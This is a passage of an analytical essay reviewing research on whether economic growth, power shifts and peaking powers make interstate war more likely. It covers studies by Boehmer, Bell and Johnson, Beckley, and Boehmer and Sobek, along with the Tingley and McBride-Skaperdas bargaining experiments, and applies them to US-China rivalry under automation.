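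These results count against the idea that growth generally makes states peaceful. But they are not evidence of preventive war, because Boehmer's theory concerns confident states, while a preventive attacker fears the future. Boehmer's measure of growth also does not show whether one side is gaining on the other. If two rivals both grow 5 percent a year, both count as fast-growing, although neither is falling behind.

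Even if growth raises the risk of war between two states, that risk can remain very low. The Correlates of War project, the standard database of wars, lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, while thousands of pairs of states could have fought. If a pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of war each year and growth doubled it, the pair would fight only once in 5,000 years on average. Great-power rivals run a higher risk than most pairs, but there are too few of them for a precise estimate.

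Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) comes closer to testing the preventive motive. The theory concerns what leaders expect, which data on past power don't measure, so they built a statistical model to predict each state's future power and used its predictions in place of leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it.

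Their measure of relative power supports the claim that expected power shifts cause wars, but it cannot show whether a larger total economy strengthens or weakens the effect. Its predictions may also differ from what leaders believed. In 1949, for instance, the American intelligence estimate of the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was off by about four years.

### Rising powers whose growth slows

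In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), the political scientist Michael Beckley examines great powers over the past 150 years whose rapid growth gave way to a long slowdown. He thinks the most dangerous moment comes when a power's rapid rise starts to falter, because it has the means to challenge others and slower growth gives it a motive to do so quickly. A booming power can wait, while a power in steep decline often has to cut its commitments.

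Beckley's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, an earlier paper, selects great powers that grew at least 3.5 percent a year for a decade or more and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. Nearly a dozen qualified, and none quietly accepted slower growth. This is a better way to choose cases than starting from famous wars, because the selection does not depend on whether a war followed.

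All the cases involve expansion abroad, which Beckley defines broadly. When American growth slowed in the late nineteenth century, the United States raised tariffs, built a large navy and fought Spain. Russia sent 170,000 troops to occupy parts of Korea and Manchuria. When its boom ended in the 1970s, Japan invested heavily in foreign companies and property and began patrolling sea lanes up to 1,000 miles from its coast. France sent troops to its former African colonies. Only some of these responses led to wars, and most targeted weaker countries rather than the leading power.

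Beckley finds that closing foreign markets and state control of much of the economy made violence more likely. Five powers met both conditions (Imperial Russia, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia), and all five used military coercion or conquest. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of a slowdown from the effects of dictatorship or ideology, and explaining Nazi Germany would require dictatorship or ideology in any case.

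According to Responsible Statecraft (2022), Brands and Beckley (2021) similarly argue in *China Is a Declining Power* that Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 started wars they had only a slim chance of winning because they expected their prospects to get worse each year. This explanation fits Japan better than Germany, since Moltke still thought in 1914 that Germany could hold its own.

Boehmer's finding that slowdowns do not cause violent conflict seems to contradict Beckley's. Both could be right, because Boehmer studied states in general and counted only violent conflicts, while Beckley studied great powers after long booms and counted many kinds of expansion. But the disagreement makes it risky to treat the pattern Beckley found as a general law.

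*The Dangers of Peak China* (Beckley, 2023) applies the theory to China, whose growth rate fell by more than half during the 2010s. Beckley argues that China responded by abandoning its earlier "peaceful rise" policy. Ageing is one cause of the slowdown. Beckley and Brands, quoted in China Leadership Monitor, estimate that China will lose about 70 million working-age adults between 2020 and 2035 and gain 130 million older people. By 2026, Beckley was describing a world of stagnating powers, which he thinks has both benefits and dangers (Tufts Now, 2026).

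Automation could improve or worsen this outlook. If machines replaced the missing workers, China would have less reason to fear that its rise was ending. But if China expected an automation boom and could not get enough chips for it, it might feel the mixture of ambition and frustration that Beckley describes. The end of a boom could also be dangerous. A country whose growth fell from 30 to 10 percent a year would meet Beckley's test for a slowdown, even though it would still be growing faster than almost any great power in history.

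### Wealth is different from growth

Other studies examine how a country's level of wealth affects its behaviour. Boehmer and Sobek (2005), in *Violent Adolescence*, find that very poor and very rich states are less likely to get into military conflicts than states in between. States at a middle level of development have the means to pursue territorial claims and still have reasons to want territory. Rich states rely more on services and trade and less on natural resources, so they have less reason to want it.

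*A Modern Peace?* (2016) reaches a compatible result for industry. Its explanation is that an industrialised state can gain more by investing at home than by conquering territory. *To conquer or compel* argues that development gives states more ability to project power but makes them less willing to fight over some issues, such as territory. These opposing effects could explain why studies that look for a single overall effect of income have found little.

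| Study | What it measures | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Boehmer | A state's own growth over several years | Growth raises the risk of violent conflict, and slowdowns do not |
| Bell and Johnson | A state's expected future chance of winning a war | A state that others expect to become stronger is more likely to come under attack |
| Beckley | A long slowdown after rapid growth | Great powers expand abroad, sometimes violently |
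| Boehmer and Sobek | A state's level of development | The risk of conflict is highest at middle levels |

A direct test of the abundance argument would have to compare rivals with similar power shifts but different growth in total output. None of these measures does that. Schneider's review *Economics and Conflict* (2010, updated 2023) makes a related criticism of the wider literature. Many studies assume that leaders avoid war when they have more to lose economically, but most do not explain clearly how those losses affect the people who make the decision.

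The studies of wealth may not hold for the United States and China as automation spreads, although both are already at least moderately rich, because the countries in the data became rich while people still did most of the work. Automation could make land and minerals valuable again and occupation easier, which would weaken the reasons rich states have had for not wanting territory.

### Tingley's experiment on decline

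Unlike historical studies, experiments can control what people expect. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game for pairs of students. In 2009, 36 students played a version in which the future mattered a lot, and another 36 played one in which it mattered little.

In each round, a rising player offers a declining player a share of a prize worth 1. If the declining player refuses, each loses 0.2 and a computer draws a winner, who takes the prize in that round and all later ones. The declining player has a 70 percent chance of winning if they refuse in the first round and a 30 percent chance if they refuse later. After each round, the game continues with a probability of 30 percent for one group and 70 percent for the other.

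The model predicts that the declining player will refuse every first-round offer if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²,

where *δ* is the chance of another round, *c* is the cost of fighting, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising player's chances of winning in the first round and afterwards. With Tingley's numbers, the dividing line is a 50 percent chance of another round. The group with a 70 percent chance should therefore always fight, while the group with a 30 percent chance should be able to agree, with the rising player offering 73 percent of the first prize.

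Each student played every other student in the session once, and then the whole session ran again. In the first run, the two groups refused offers almost equally often. The table shows the second run, when the students had more experience.

| First-round offers | Refused when the chance of another round was 30 percent | Refused when it was 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| At least half of the prize | 45% | 61% |
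| At least 70 percent of the prize | 35% | 61% |

If the length of the future had no effect, a gap this large across all offers would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. For offers of at least 70 percent of the prize, the figure is less than 1 percent. These generous offers are the better test because students in both groups refused nearly all offers below half.

The students' choices moved in the predicted direction but were far from the model's exact predictions. Many fought when they should have agreed, partly because rising players offered too little. With a 30 percent chance of another round, the average offer in the second run was 63 percent of the prize instead of 73 percent. Many others accepted offers they should have refused under the model. This matters for the growth thresholds in earlier sections because even people playing a simple game with known odds do not switch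 from peace to war at a precise point.

### McBride and Skaperdas's experiment on arms

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, found a similar effect in a game in which neither side was declining. Their 72 participants played in pairs for a prize of 100 points per round. Each player had to spend 30 points on arms in the first round. If both chose to settle, they split the prize equally and kept spending on arms in every later round. If either chose conflict, it destroyed 30 points of the first round's prize, and a random draw gave one player the rest. The winner then received the full 100 points in each later round and no longer needed arms.

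Conflict wastes 30 points now but saves the pair 60 points in every later round, so the pair gains on average if the chance of another round is above one in three.

| Chance of another round | Average points per player from settling | Average points per player from conflict | Participants who chose conflict | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
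| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The figures in the last column are much lower than the share of individuals who chose to settle because either player could start a conflict alone. When the chance of another round was 75 percent, about a third of participants chose to settle, but only 8 percent of pairs did.

As in Root's repeated game, the prospect of meeting again does not help the players cooperate, because the loser of a conflict cannot retaliate.

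### What the games imply about growth

Both experiments made the future more important by making later rounds more likely, not by increasing the prize. A larger future prize would not necessarily have the same effect, and the models behind the two games differ on this point.

In Tingley's game, growth after the first round would make war more likely. If there is a 30 percent chance of another round and the cost of fighting stays at 0.2, then by the original model's reasoning the declining player should refuse any offer once each later prize is more than about 2.6 times the first. As in the earlier bargaining example, this is because the rising player can offer no more than the current prize.

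In McBride and Skaperdas's game, the effect of growth depends on which prizes grow and whether the cost of arms changes. If only later prizes grew, the choice between conflict and settling would stay the same, because conflict would still waste 30 points and save 60 in each later round. If the first prize grew too, conflict would destroy more. With a 50 percent chance of another round, settling would become better once every prize was worth more than 200 points. But if the players could choose how much to spend on arms, the size of the prize would again not affect the choice.

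Smith and colleagues (2014) built on this experiment in *The Costs of Conflict*. They argue that it is more realistic to assume the damage from conflict depends on how heavily the two sides are armed, and that cooperation is then more likely. This supports the earlier point that growth could favour peace by paying for more destructive weapons.

The stakes in all of these games were far lower than in war. The participants were students who earned about $17 to $34 on average, and losing cost them a few dollars. Tingley acknowledges that political leaders might behave differently, but sees no clear reason why a longer future would affect them in the opposite way. It seems reasonable to expect the effect to have the same direction for leaders, but not the same size, because a leader facing nuclear retaliation has far more to lose than a share of later prizes.

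A more direct experiment would vary the size of later prizes while keeping Tingley's power shift and the chance of another round the same. It could also vary whether the rising player can make a binding promise to share those prizes. Comparing these versions would show whether people respond to growth itself or to their confidence in receiving a share.
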